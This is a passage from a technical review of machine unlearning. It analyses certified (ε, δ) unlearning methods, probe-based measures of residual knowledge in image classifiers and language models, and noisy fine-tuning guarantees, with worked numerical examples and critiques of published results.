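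½ × b × s + ½ × λ × e/s,

where b is the curvature of the retained loss and e is the expected squared difference between the two models. The first term is the damage to the retained loss and the second is the remaining information. The best choice is s = √(λe/b), so a direction with a sixteenth of the curvature gets four times the variance.

In practice, the method estimates the curvature with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions on the retained set respond to changes in the weights. The noise is therefore largest on weights that matter little to the retained set, including those that matter mainly to the forget set. A fuller version of the method corrects the weights before adding noise, but the curvature approximation that was feasible to compute was too crude for that step in deep networks.

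The method assumes that the forget set is small, that the loss on the retained data is roughly quadratic near the solution, and that training is stable, meaning that leaving out a few examples, with the same random seed, changes the final weights only slightly. To make stability more plausible, Golatkar and colleagues start both models from the same pretrained network, so the bound can't cover any data used in pretraining.

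The comparison also adds the same kind of noise to the retrained model. In the three-weight example, noise of variance 100 gives either model's prediction on the forget example a standard deviation of about 12. An attacker can't tell the models apart, but both models' predictions on that input are useless.

In a test that removed 100 images of one category from a small CIFAR-10 network, Fisher noise left the network less accurate than retraining did. The two methods gave fairly close error rates on the forget images, 23.3% with Fisher noise and 19.3% after retraining. But the network with Fisher noise also misclassified 8.0% of the retained images, while the retrained network made no errors on them. Test error was 19.8% with Fisher noise and 14.6% after retraining.

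The bound on the remaining information was about 33,400 nats in this test and 3,300 in a similar test on celebrity faces. The answer to a yes-or-no question about the forget set, such as whether it contains a particular person, carries at most 0.69 nats, so neither bound rules out a complete leak. The divergence fell below 1 nat only in a small logistic regression problem. The definition is sound, but for deep networks the bound was far too loose to show that anything had been forgotten.

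### Four places to look

Residual information can be in the weights, the internal activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), or the outputs on the forget set or similar inputs. The weights determine the activations and outputs for any given input, so if the unlearned and reference weights have nearly the same distribution, their activations and outputs do too. A small distance between the weights does not guarantee this, as Guo and colleagues showed with a weight of 0.001 that should have been exactly zero.

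A model can match a retrained model's outputs and still have different weights. Golatkar and colleagues demonstrate this with a method they call hiding, which removes one category from the network's final layer. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network and the retrained network both had 100% error on the deleted category and no errors on the retained images. Their error rates on test images were 21.0% and 21.1%, respectively. But hiding left every earlier layer unchanged, and the network quickly relearned the category when training resumed.

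Matching the retrained model's outputs on the forget set also doesn't guarantee matching them on nearby inputs. In the three-weight example, a model with weights (2, 0, 1) predicts 2 on the retained example and 1 on the forget example, exactly as the retrained model does. If the forget input changes from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1.2), this model predicts 1.2, but the retrained model still predicts 1.

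### Recognizing altered copies

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, look for this difference in image classifiers. They test whether an unlearned model recognizes slightly altered copies of a forget image more often than a retrained model does, and define residual knowledge as the ratio

r = Pr[unlearned model labels an altered copy correctly] / Pr[retrained model labels an altered copy correctly].

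Both probabilities are estimated from 100 randomly altered copies of the image. If the unlearned model recognizes 90 of the copies and the retrained model recognizes 60, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains some information about the image.

They removed 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from a much smaller version with five categories, in each case half of one category. They then added random noise to the pixels with a standard deviation of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three brightness levels out of 255. On the small dataset, after an unlearning method that approximates the network as linear in its weights, 11% of the forget images had a ratio above 1. On full CIFAR-10, after fine-tuning on the retained set with added noise, 8.5% did. When the noise added to the pixels was 0.031, the shares were 48% on the small dataset and 7% on full CIFAR-10.

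On the small dataset, the unlearned model misclassified 7% of the unaltered forget images and the retrained model 13%, so the unlearned model must have been right where the retrained model was wrong on at least 6% of them. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless report that no forget image had a ratio above 1 without pixel noise, which makes the problem seem limited to images with added noise. Their count presumably excludes the images that only the retrained model got wrong, because the ratio for those images has a denominator of zero.

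Some of the 11% and 8.5% may be ordinary variation between training runs. Two networks trained on the same retained set from different random seeds also disagree about some noisy images, and each would have a ratio above 1 on part of the forget set. Hsu and colleagues compare the retrained model only with itself, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. A second retrained model would have been a useful comparison.

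### Is disagreement unavoidable?

Hsu and colleagues argue that unlearned and retrained models must disagree near the forget set when inputs have many dimensions, even if the unlearning has an (ε, δ) certificate. Their argument uses the isoperimetric inequality, a geometric result about how quickly a region grows when its boundary moves outward. They treat each input as a point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. If a region covers at least half of the sphere, the points within a distance τ of it cover all but a fraction of at most

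√(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)τ²/2).

For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, if two models disagree on half of all points, nearly every point is a short distance from a disagreement. About 16% of points are farther than τ = 0.03 from one, and fewer than one in a million are farther than τ = 0.1.

The geometry is correct, but the argument depends on the assumption that the models already disagree on half of the sphere. Hsu and colleagues consider this assumption easy to satisfy when there are more than two categories. However, almost all points on the sphere look like random static, and the models in their experiments disagreed on only 6% to 18% of the unaltered forget images.

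The step from geometry to certified unlearning is even weaker. An (ε, δ) certificate implies that the probabilities of a model under the two procedures differ by more than a factor of e^(2ε) with probability at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). The proof uses this upper bound as the actual probability. This is wrong because every certificate with positive ε and δ is satisfied by exact retraining, for which such a difference never occurs. Even if the bound were the actual probability, the result would guarantee little, since at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 that probability is about 0.003%.

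An (ε, δ) certificate also covers predictions on altered images, because a prediction on any input is computed from the weights, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that calculations on a model preserve the (ε, δ) inequality. Their experiments are better evidence than their theorem, but they are evidence about methods whose measured forgetting looked adequate, not about the limits of certificates.

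### Unlearning the neighbourhood

The proposed remedy, RURK (robust unlearning against residual knowledge), is a form of repair fine-tuning that lowers the loss on the retained set while raising it on the forget images and noisy copies of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, one noisy copy of each forget image was enough, and the method ran for two passes.

RURK kept the average ratio near 1 for small amounts of noise and pushed it below 1 for larger amounts. Naive fine-tuning left the ratio about as high as in the original model. RURK also had the smallest average gap from retraining, 2.65 points, across retained accuracy, forget error, test accuracy and a membership inference attack. The same objective without the noisy copies had a gap of 2.71 points, so the copies made almost no difference to these standard measures.

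A model with a ratio below 1 can still differ from the retrained model. The table shows, for full CIFAR-10, how often each model's prediction on a noisy forget image differed from the retrained model's.

| Model | No noise | Noise of 0.0125 | Noise of 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 15% | 26% |
| Fine-tuning with added noise | 18% | 49% | 80% |
| RURK | 15% | 24% | 53% |

At every level of noise, RURK's predictions differed from the retrained model's more often than the original model's did, although the original had not undergone unlearning. At the highest level, RURK misclassified 62% of the copies and the retrained model 27%. Hsu and colleagues regard a ratio below 1 as more tolerable than one above 1, which is reasonable for someone worried about being recognized by a face scanner. But an attacker who wants to know which images the operator deleted could look for images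 that the model misclassifies unusually often when noise is added.

### What a language model's hidden states contain

Researchers have also looked for residual information inside language models. In 2024, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one model into another as it runs, to find which components cause an unlearned model to stop answering. It concluded that fine-tuning methods mainly change how a model retrieves knowledge and don't erase it from the weights.

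In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) try to formalize this kind of observation as a theorem. A language model converts the text so far (the context) into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next word, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The hidden state can therefore move in some direction without changing the probabilities, even if its position along that direction indicates the sensitive answer.

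Their theorem gives two bounds for such a direction:

information about the answer in the hidden state ≥ ½ × log(1 + N/σ²)

information about the answer in the output, given the context ≤ κ² × V

Each answer has an average position along the direction, and V is the variance of these positions. N is their entropy power, a measure of spread that equals V if the positions follow a normal distribution. The variance of the random noise around each position is σ², and κ measures how strongly the final layer responds to movement along the direction. With N = V = 100, σ² = 1 and κ = 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 2.3 nats of information about the answer, and the output contains at most 0.01 nats. Reducing κ reduces the information in the output without changing the information in the hidden state.

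The lower bound assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent of both the context and the answer, which an ordinary language model doesn't satisfy. Reisizadeh and colleagues define the hidden state as a function of the context, with no randomness, so the context and the answer completely determine the noise. The noise can then be independent of them only if it is constant. The theorem would fit a model that adds random noise to its hidden states.

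The answers also have to vary continuously. If the answer comes from a finite list, such as a list of years, then N is zero and the lower bound on the information is only zero.

The two bounds aren't directly comparable either, because only the upper bound assumes the context is known. For a fixed set of weights, the context determines the hidden state, so someone who knows the context learns nothing more about the answer from the hidden state. The lower bound can therefore count information that was already in the prompt. No theorem is needed to show that a final layer can ignore part of a hidden state, but experiments are needed to determine whether answers remain in the ignored part after unlearning.

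### Probing the layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder, or probe, on the hidden states of each layer. They trained each probe to produce answers to 80% of the forget set's questions and tested it on the other 20%. Earlier studies often used simpler probes that only chose among a few given answers.

In one example from a set of news articles, a model unlearned with NPO was asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. It answered 2004, but a probe on one of its later layers produced the correct answer, 2005. Across three benchmarks and several unlearning methods, probes often recovered more than the models' outputs revealed. This was also true of RMU, which is designed to disturb hidden states on the text to be forgotten and had done well under the simpler probes.

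Given these results, we can't safely infer from a model's answers that its activations contain none of the forgotten information. But the results don't measure residual information in the strict sense, because Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't probe a retrained model. One of the benchmarks has 400 questions about 20 fictitious authors. If the 80–20 split puts questions about the same author in both the training and test sets, the probe could learn about the author in training and use that to answer the test questions. A probe trained on a retrained model's activations could do the same, so its score would show how much of the recovery comes from the probe itself.

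Their unlearning method, PARS, trains probes on several layers and then changes the model to make those probes fail, while also training on the retained set. On the fictitious authors, it reduced the score for correct answers to 13.0, compared with 26.7 for the original model and 15.6 for the best alternative. The worst leak among 64 sampled answers per question still scored 73.7, compared with 84.3 for the original. The paper's introduction claims perfect forgetting and an 82.7% reduction in this leakage, which these scores don't support.

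A different concern is that a membership inference score may be too low. The score measures how predictable the forget text is to the model, and Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower values as better. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. A model not trained on the text would probably have a moderately low score, so such an extreme one may draw attention to the text. Golatkar and colleagues saw a similar problem with random labels, which made a network so uncertain about the forget images that they stood out. They call this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph made it famous.

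### Why averages mislead

Two models can have the same accuracy on the forget set and still disagree about every image. If the set has two images, and a retrained model recognizes only the first while an unlearned model recognizes only the second, both have 50% accuracy. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. Two models that give the correct label probabilities of 88% and 99.97% both classify the image correctly, but the second is much more likely to have trained on it.

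Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, therefore compare models one example at a time. Their score for an image is the log-odds of its correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to that label. They run unlearning and retraining many times with different forget sets, which gives each image a distribution of scores under each procedure. Distribution non-overlap, or DNO, is the average over images of

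½ × [(1 − overlap when the image is retained) + (1 − overlap when the image is forgotten)].

The overlap is the area under both the unlearned and the retrained distributions, ∫ min(P, Q). DNO is 0 if the distributions are identical for every image and 1 if they never overlap.

The table compares DNO with an average measure called ToW, short for Tug-of-War, on CIFAR-10 with random forget sets. ToW multiplies three scores for how closely a model's accuracy matches that of a retrained model on the test, forget and retained data, and 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the accuracy of an attacker who knows the unlearning method and tries to distinguish forgotten images from images the model never saw. Guessing would give 50%.

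| Method | ToW | DNO | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.065 | 50.0% |
| Naive fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.339 | 70.0% |
| MinNorm-OG | 0.88 | 0.636 | 81.8% |
| SalUn | 0.95 | 0.901 | 92.4% |
| SALA | 0.97 | 0.137 | 52.2% |

SalUn came within about two percentage points of retraining on all three accuracies, which accounts for its ToW of 0.95. Yet its score distributions barely overlapped with those of retraining, and the attack identified forgotten images 92% of the time. Naive fine-tuning did worse on average accuracy but considerably better on individual images. It still fell short, since the attack worked 70% of the time and the settings that Xiao and colleagues chose reduced accuracy on the retained set to 95.8%. An operator who relied on average accuracy would have picked SalUn, even though it exposed more of the deleted images.

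Averages can also hide differences within the forget set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Hsu and colleagues, fine-tuning with added noise made the model much worse overall at recognizing noisy forget images. At a noise level of 0.0125, it misclassified 50% of them, compared with 15% for the retrained model. At almost the same noise level, 8.5% of the images had a ratio above 1.

### Giving every example a target

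SALA, the method in the last row of the table, adds a target for each image to an existing unlearning method, in this case SalUn. For each image, it first estimates how the score is distributed among models trained on that image and among models that weren't. The target is the first distribution if the image is retained and the second if it is to be forgotten. Fine-tuning then penalizes the squared distance, measured in standard deviations, between each image's score and its target.

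If every score moved to the exact centre of its target, the results would vary too little from run to run, which would also distinguish them from the results of retraining. SALA therefore shifts each target by a random amount at the start of a run. It stops when 95% of the scores are within two standard deviations of their shifted targets.

Xiao and colleagues prove that DNO is then at most

√(2 × (1 − BC)),

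where BC, the Bhattacharyya coefficient, measures the similarity of two distributions and equals 1 if they are identical. The theorem uses the lowest BC that the stopping rule allows. It assumes that an image's scores follow a normal distribution across runs, both for retraining and for SALA, and that the targets are exactly right. Xiao and colleagues give a value of about 0.10 for the bound, with the further assumption that the random shifts are uncorrelated with the errors that remain.

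That value depends on how one reads the theorem, which requires a minimum ratio of the standard deviation of SALA's scores to that of the target. The published formula sets this minimum to the variance of the random shifts, about 0.88, which gives a bound of 0.18. Using the shifts' standard deviation instead, about 0.94, gives the quoted 0.10. The algebra supports this second version if the shifts and errors are uncorrelated.

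Xiao and colleagues say that the bound matches a measured DNO of about 0.11. Their detailed results are 0.137 on CIFAR-10, 0.127 on ImageNet and 0.105 on a collection of Wikipedia text, all above the bound of 0.10. An upper bound can't be lower than the quantity it bounds, so either the assumptions are only approximately right or the measurements are too high. Overly high measurements are probably part of the reason, because retraining has a measured DNO of 0.065 on CIFAR-10 when it should have zero.

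Satisfying the stopping rule also does not ensure that the theorem's guarantee applies to every image. The theorem requires each image's score to be near its target in 95% of runs, but the stopping rule checks only that 95% of images are near their targets in one run. If the same 5% of images missed their targets every time, every run would satisfy the rule, but the guarantee would not cover those images. Because the rule averages over images, the ones it misses could be the hardest to forget. SALA partly addresses this by applying the 95% requirement separately to a group of hard forget images, but the same problem can occur within that group.

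To produce the targets for their best CIFAR-10 results, Xiao and colleagues trained 64 extra models on different subsets of the data. Another version takes about as much compute as one ordinary training run. For part of the original run, it trains two models on complementary halves of the data, so that each image is new to one of them, and then merges the two. With this version, DNO rises to 0.251 and the attack's accuracy to 56.0%.

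## When does fine-tuning come with a formal guarantee?

An (ε, δ) certificate limits what any attack can find, whereas a model that passes every test may still contain residual information. A method needs two things to be certified: a proven limit on the distance between the unlearned model and a reference model, and enough random noise to hide a difference of that size. The distance is easiest to bound when the loss has only one minimum.

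### One Newton step and the gradient it leaves

Guo and colleagues certify unlearning for linear classifiers trained with weight decay. The loss of these classifiers is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. Retraining on the retained data therefore leads to the same minimum from any starting weights, and unlearning only has to reach that minimum with less computation.

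As in the regression method of Xie and colleagues, the gradient on the retained set at the original weights is −g, where g is the forget example's gradient, including its share of the weight decay. The Newton step combines this gradient with H, the curvature of the retained loss, to estimate where the new minimum is:

new weights = original weights + H⁻¹ × g.

With squared error, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the step lands exactly on the retrained model and ε is 0 without any noise. The curvature of the logistic loss varies, so the step misses slightly. The gradient of the retained loss is zero at the retrained weights but small and nonzero at the new ones. Someone who knows the retained set could calculate this leftover gradient, and its direction might identify the deleted example.

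For logistic regression on input vectors of length at most 1, the leftover gradient has a length of at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)), where λ is the strength of the weight decay and n is the number of training examples. With λ = 0.01 and about 100,000 examples, the bound is about 0.1. Reducing λ to 0.001 would raise it to about 10.

Guo and colleagues hide this gradient with noise added during the original training. They draw a random vector b and add its dot product with the weights to the loss, so training stops where the gradient of the ordinary loss is −b instead of zero. After a deletion, an observer who calculates the gradient of the ordinary loss on the retained set finds −b plus the leftover gradient, while a retrained model would give a fresh random vector. If the leftover gradient is short compared with the typical entries of b, the observer can hardly tell the two cases apart.

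At ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, each entry of b needs a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the bound on the leftover gradient. The operator chooses the noise before knowing how many deletion requests will come. Each deletion adds to the total leftover gradient, and when that total exceeds what the noise can hide, the operator has to retrain. Guo and colleagues also derive a bound from the actual data. In their tests, this bound was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst-case bound and allowed correspondingly more deletions.

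They tested the method on a million photographs of scenes, using features from a network trained on public images. Allowing for more than 10,000 deletions lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to retrain the linear classifier. Unusual examples used up more of the budget. In a test on handwritten threes and eights, oddly shaped digits tended to move the weights more than typical ones.

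### Descending to the only minimum

Calculating and inverting the curvature matrix takes a lot of computation when a model has many weights. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, use ordinary gradient descent on the retained data instead. Their method is naive fine-tuning with noise added at the end, and it comes with a formal guarantee when the loss is strongly convex.

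Their proof begins by bounding how far one deletion can move the minimum. Suppose that no single example's gradient is longer than L, and that the loss curves upward by at least m in every direction. Then the minimum of the average loss over n examples moves by at most

2L/(mn).

Each of the n training examples contributes only 1/n of the average gradient, so deleting one changes the gradient only slightly. When the loss curves strongly, a change that small moves the minimum only a short distance.

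Gradient descent then closes the gap geometrically. If the curvature is at most M in any direction, each step with a suitable learning rate multiplies the distance to the new minimum by at most

r = (M − m)/(M + m).

With L = 1, m = 0.1, M = 1 and 10,000 examples, a deletion moves the minimum by at most 0.002, and r is about 0.82. Ten steps leave at most 13% of the gap, and twenty leave less than 2%.

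Adding Gaussian noise to the published weights hides the residual information. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem of Neel and colleagues requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0061 per weight after ten steps and 0.0007 after twenty. An operator can therefore add less noise by running more steps for each deletion request.

The error also doesn't build up over a long series of deletions, because each round of descent shrinks the error left by previous rounds. In Guo and colleagues' method, the total error grows with every deletion. The simplest version of the descent method requires the operator to keep the noiseless weights secret and start the next round from them. The operator can instead start from the published weights, but this takes extra steps to recover from the noise.

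### What goes wrong with many minima

Both the distance bound and the convergence rate depend on m. When many settings of the weights fit the retained data equally well, the loss is flat in the directions that connect them, so m is 0. The bound 2L/(mn) is then infinite and r is 1, so descent is not guaranteed to close any of the gap.

The three-weight example shows that this isn't just a weakness of the proof. Its original weights are already at a minimum of the retained loss, so gradient descent never moves them. The curvature is zero in some directions, so H has no inverse and the Newton step fails too.

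Weight decay gives a linear model a single minimum again, but at the usual strengths it closes the gap very slowly. In a deep network, the loss can have separate minima that a little weight decay doesn't merge. Guo and colleagues say their method doesn't support models with non-convex losses, and in a deep network they apply it only to the last, linear layer.

### Clip, step, add noise

The noisy fine-tuning of Koloskova and colleagues doesn't need a single minimum. Earlier certificates for non-convex models required a smooth loss, and most of them also required the operator to know a number for how smooth it was, which is rarely possible for a neural network. Noisy fine-tuning replaces these assumptions with limits that the operator imposes:

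1. Clip the original model. If its weight vector is longer than C₀, shrink it to length C₀.
2. Calculate the gradient on a batch of retained examples, and shrink it to length C₁ if it is longer.
3. Take a step of size γ along the clipped gradient, with optional weight decay.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the proof gives the desired ε and δ.
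6. Continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained set, without clipping or noise.

The proof compares two runs of this procedure on the same retained data, one starting from the original model and the other from the retrained model. After clipping, both starting points lie within C₀ of zero, so they are at most 2C₀ apart. At each step, the two clipped gradients can point in opposite directions and push the runs up to another 2γC₁ apart. After T steps without weight decay, the noise therefore has to mask a distance of at most 2C₀ + 2γC₁T.

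Theorem 4.1 gives a noise variance that is sufficient:

σ² = 9 × log(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

This holds for any loss and any way of training the original model, provided ε is less than 3 × log(1/δ). With δ = 0.00001, that allows ε up to about 34.

In this proof, noise removes the forget set's influence, helped by clipping and any weight decay. The gradient steps on the retained data limit the damage to the model, but they enter the proof only as something that might drive the two runs apart. In Neel and colleagues' method, by contrast, gradient descent removes the forget set's influence and noise masks the small remainder.

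### Why many noisy steps need less noise each

Hiding a distance a with noise of variance σ² leaves a Rényi divergence of order α, the measure that Radić and colleagues also used, equal to α × a²/(2σ²). Because the divergence grows with the square of the distance, hiding a long distance in pieces produces less total divergence than hiding it all at once. Hiding a distance of 40 in one step produces a divergence proportional to 40², or 1,600, while hiding 0.2 in each of 200 steps produces a total proportional to 200 × 0.2², or 8.

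The gradients reduce this saving. If they add 40 over the 200 steps, the noise in each step has to hide 0.4, and the squares sum to 32. That is still a fiftieth of 1,600, so the same guarantee needs about a fiftieth of the variance in each step.

This argument works only if an observer sees just the final weights. The first addition of noise is far too small to hide the whole difference between the two runs, so anyone who obtained the intermediate weights could exploit that difference.

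The ordinary fine-tuning in step 6 can't weaken the certificate, because calculations on the noisy weights preserve the (ε, δ) inequality. This holds even with random batches, as long as fine-tuning uses only the noisy model and the retained data. If the operator also trained the model to match the original model's predictions, the proof would no longer apply.

### The formula in numbers

Suppose C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, γ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, with no weight decay. More steps spread the noise more thinly but let the gradients push the runs further apart. The best balance is at

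T = C₀/(γC₁) = 200,

where the variance is 9 × 11.5 × 40²/200, or about 829 for each weight at each step. The table shows the result for other numbers of steps, along with the typical length of the noise vector in a network with 20,000 weights.

| Noisy steps | Variance per weight per step | Length of the noise in each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,900 | 28,900 |
| 10 | 4,570 | 9,560 |
| 50 | 1,300 | 5,090 |
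| 200 | 829 | 4,070 |
| 1,000 | 1,490 | 5,460 |

A simpler method, output perturbation, clips the model and adds noise once. That noise needs a variance of about 37,600, which is 45 times the variance of the noise added at each of the 200 steps.

Even so, a variance of 829 per weight at each step is far too much. The clipped model has a length of at most 20, so the noise in a single step is about 200 times as long as the model. A gradient step can move the weights by at most 0.1, which is far too little to counteract that noise. Over 200 steps, the variance adds up to about 165,800 per weight, more than four times what output perturbation adds. Each step adds less noise than output perturbation, but unless something shrinks the noise from earlier steps, spreading the noise over many steps makes the final model worse.

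Koloskova and colleagues use strong weight decay for this purpose in their experiments. One setting keeps C₀, C₁ and γ as above but adds a decay strength of 50, so each step halves the weights. This also halves the distance between the two runs and the noise from earlier steps. For this setting, the second part of Theorem 4.1 gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 per weight after 30 steps, compared with 28.8 in the 200-step case without decay.

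They also replace the theorem's simple formula with more precise accounting, which would reduce the required noise to about 1.4. But the noise they list for these values is only about 0.26. With that much noise, their detailed bound limits the Rényi divergence of order α to about α, which at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to an ε of at least 6.6, not the stated 1. The other listed settings that were checked show the same discrepancy. This doesn't affect the theorem, but the experiments seem to support a weaker guarantee than the paper reports.

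### What happened in the experiments

The networks were very small by current standards, with about 4,000 weights for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 10% of the training data. The table shows how many passes over the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Model clipping" is a variant that at every step clips the whole weight vector instead of the gradient.

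| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Noisy fine-tuning needed fewer passes than retraining at every accuracy target, but the reduction shrank from up to half at low targets to about a quarter at 50%. It was only slightly faster than output perturbation, and part of that difference may come from the accounting, because the noise listed for output perturbation matches ε = 1, a stricter standard than noisy fine-tuning met.

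The variant with model clipping has a different proof. Clipping brings the two runs within a fixed distance of each other at every step, and each addition of noise then multiplies δ by a factor below 1 while ε stays the same. If the noise's standard deviation per weight equals the clipping length and ε is 1, the factor is about 0.51, and 18 steps bring δ below 0.00001. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but each step discards a lot of the model.

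Fewer than 100 noisy steps, less than a third of one pass over the CIFAR-10 data, were enough in every experiment. The rest of the computation was ordinary fine-tuning. In the run with 30 noisy steps, accuracy fell almost to zero, then overtook that of retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning.

Koloskova and colleagues take this recovery as a sign that the model still contains useful information from its original training. The settings make that hard to believe. Weights with a length of 20 shrink to about 0.00000002 after being halved thirty times, while the gradient steps contribute at most 0.2 and the accumulated noise has a length of about 41. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore starts from almost random weights, as one might expect from a guarantee that holds for any starting model. Its advantage over retraining may come from something else, such as the scale of those random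 weights. Most of the other CIFAR-10 settings clip the model to a length of 1 or less and then add noise that is usually tens of units long.

Results were closer to practical use when a ResNet-18 trained on public images supplied the features and only a three-layer network on top needed unlearning. The certificate then covers the whole model, because the ResNet-18 was never trained on the forget set. The combined network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 passes, about 10% faster than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

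### Noise that depends on the retained set

The formulas so far allow for the worst possible data. Real data are usually better than this worst case, and three papers from 2026 use that to reduce the noise.

Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, start from the fact that unlearning and retraining end with the same retained set. The noise only has to hide which examples were deleted, not which ones remain. They therefore define the retain sensitivity of a calculation f on a retained set R as

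the largest ‖f(R ∪ Z) − f(R)‖ over all sets Z of at most m extra examples,

where m is the number of deletions to allow for. The usual measure, global sensitivity, takes the largest change over all pairs of datasets that differ by at most m examples.

Suppose f is the median of numbers between 0 and 100, and the retained values are 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52. One extra value can move the median by at most 0.5. With the values 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, an extra 100 would move it by 50, so global sensitivity is a hundred times larger. Their Theorem 2.8 shows that Gaussian noise with standard deviation

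(retain sensitivity/ε) × √(2 × log(1.25/δ))

is enough for (ε, δ)-unlearning. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, that is about 4.8 for the well-behaved data. Calibrating to global sensitivity would require about 480, which makes the median useless.

Both runs in the comparison can calculate the same noise level from R, so the level reveals nothing about the deletion. Private training can't set its noise level this way, because it has to hide differences between datasets that would require different amounts of noise.

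For a strongly convex loss, the noise required depends on the curvature of the loss on the retained set. A worst-case analysis can assume only the curvature from weight decay, λ, but the retained examples usually add more. If the total is λ_R, the noise needed to release the original model is multiplied by λ/λ_R. For one Newton step, it is multiplied by (λ/λ_R)³, because curvature affects both the size of the gap and the accuracy of the step. With λ = 0.0001 and λ_R = 0.01, the noise falls a hundredfold and a millionfold, respectively. Neel and colleagues' descent method also benefits, because the gap starts smaller and closes faster when the loss is better conditioned.

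Heinzler and colleagues tested both methods with logistic regression on handwritten digits, after compressing each image to between 15 and 50 numbers. With weak weight decay, noise based on the retained set gave accuracy close to that of retraining, while noise based on global sensitivity often reduced it to chance.

The compression was important because λ_R is the curvature in the flattest direction, and a linear model with more weights than retained examples always has some direction in which the data add no curvature. For such a model, λ_R equals λ and the advantage disappears, so the method helps least in the overparameterized case where naive fine-tuning fails. Heinzler and colleagues also leave open how to calculate retain sensitivity efficiently. If the method had to retrain to find the right noise level, it would save no computation.

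### Noise for each deleted example

Retain sensitivity still accounts for the deletion of any possible example. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) instead sets the noise for the particular example to be deleted. An example that the model would have predicted well even without training on it has small gradients during training and needs little noise to hide it.

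If the original training involves no randomness, the operator can measure this influence exactly. At every step, training with and without example i differs by that example's gradient. The operator keeps one running total per example:

new total = c × old total + η × (length of the example's gradient),

where η is the learning rate and c is a factor of at most 1 by which each training step shrinks any existing difference between the two runs. When a deletion request arrives, the operator runs K steps of noisy gradient descent on the retained set. If c = 1, the noise at each step needs a standard deviation of

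total/(μ × √K),

where μ depends on ε and δ and is about 0.27 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Four times as many steps halve the noise in each one. A total of 0.01 and 100 steps, for instance, require a standard deviation of about 0.004, and an example with ten times the influence requires ten times as much.

In their main experiment, a linear model with 1,537 weights estimated the distance to objects from small patches of photographs, using features from a frozen public network. The training itself included noise, so they used bounds on each example's influence that hold with high probability. Across the 38,400 training patches, the noise needed for an individual patch was a median of 11 times smaller than the noise needed to cover every patch, and it was at least two times smaller for 98.9% of patches.

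The certificate also applies to a model that hasn't finished converging, a case where the Newton step of Guo and colleagues works badly. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate had an ε of about 4,000 because the original model was still some way from its minimum. It became competitive only after about 5,000 steps. The method of Benarroch and colleagues gave ε values between roughly 1 and 10 throughout.

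This precision narrows the guarantee to one request on one dataset. It doesn't cover comparisons between deleting one person's example and deleting another's. The noise level also depends on the deleted example, so an observer who learned the noise level would learn something about how unusual that example was. Benarroch and colleagues separately calculate how much disclosing the noise level would reveal.

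The theory assumes that training steps never move two nearby models further apart. Convex losses satisfy this with a small enough learning rate, but deep networks generally don't. For noisy training, the full proof covers only ridge regression, because the distribution of the example's influence at each step is known in that case.

### One subspace at a time

Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning works for any network in principle, but its damage grows with the number of weights. In a network with d weights, noise with a standard deviation of σ per weight has a total length of about σ√d, while the clipped gradient's maximum length doesn't grow with d. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) demonstrates this damage on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% during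 the noisy phase and didn't recover after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

They divide the space of possible weight changes into k perpendicular subspaces, or blocks, which together cover every direction. They then run noisy fine-tuning on each block in turn while the others stay frozen. Finally, they fine-tune the whole network in the ordinary way, as before.

The noise variance in each direction stays the same. Each block gets only 1/k of the allowed divergence, which on its own would require k times the variance, but random blocks of equal size also each contain only about 1/k of the squared distance to hide, which cancels the increase. Each step therefore disturbs fewer directions. In a network with a million weights and σ = 0.25, the noise in one step has a length of about 250 if it covers all the weights and about 79 if it covers one of ten blocks. The gradient steps then have less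 damage to repair at a time, although every direction has received the full amount of noise by the end.

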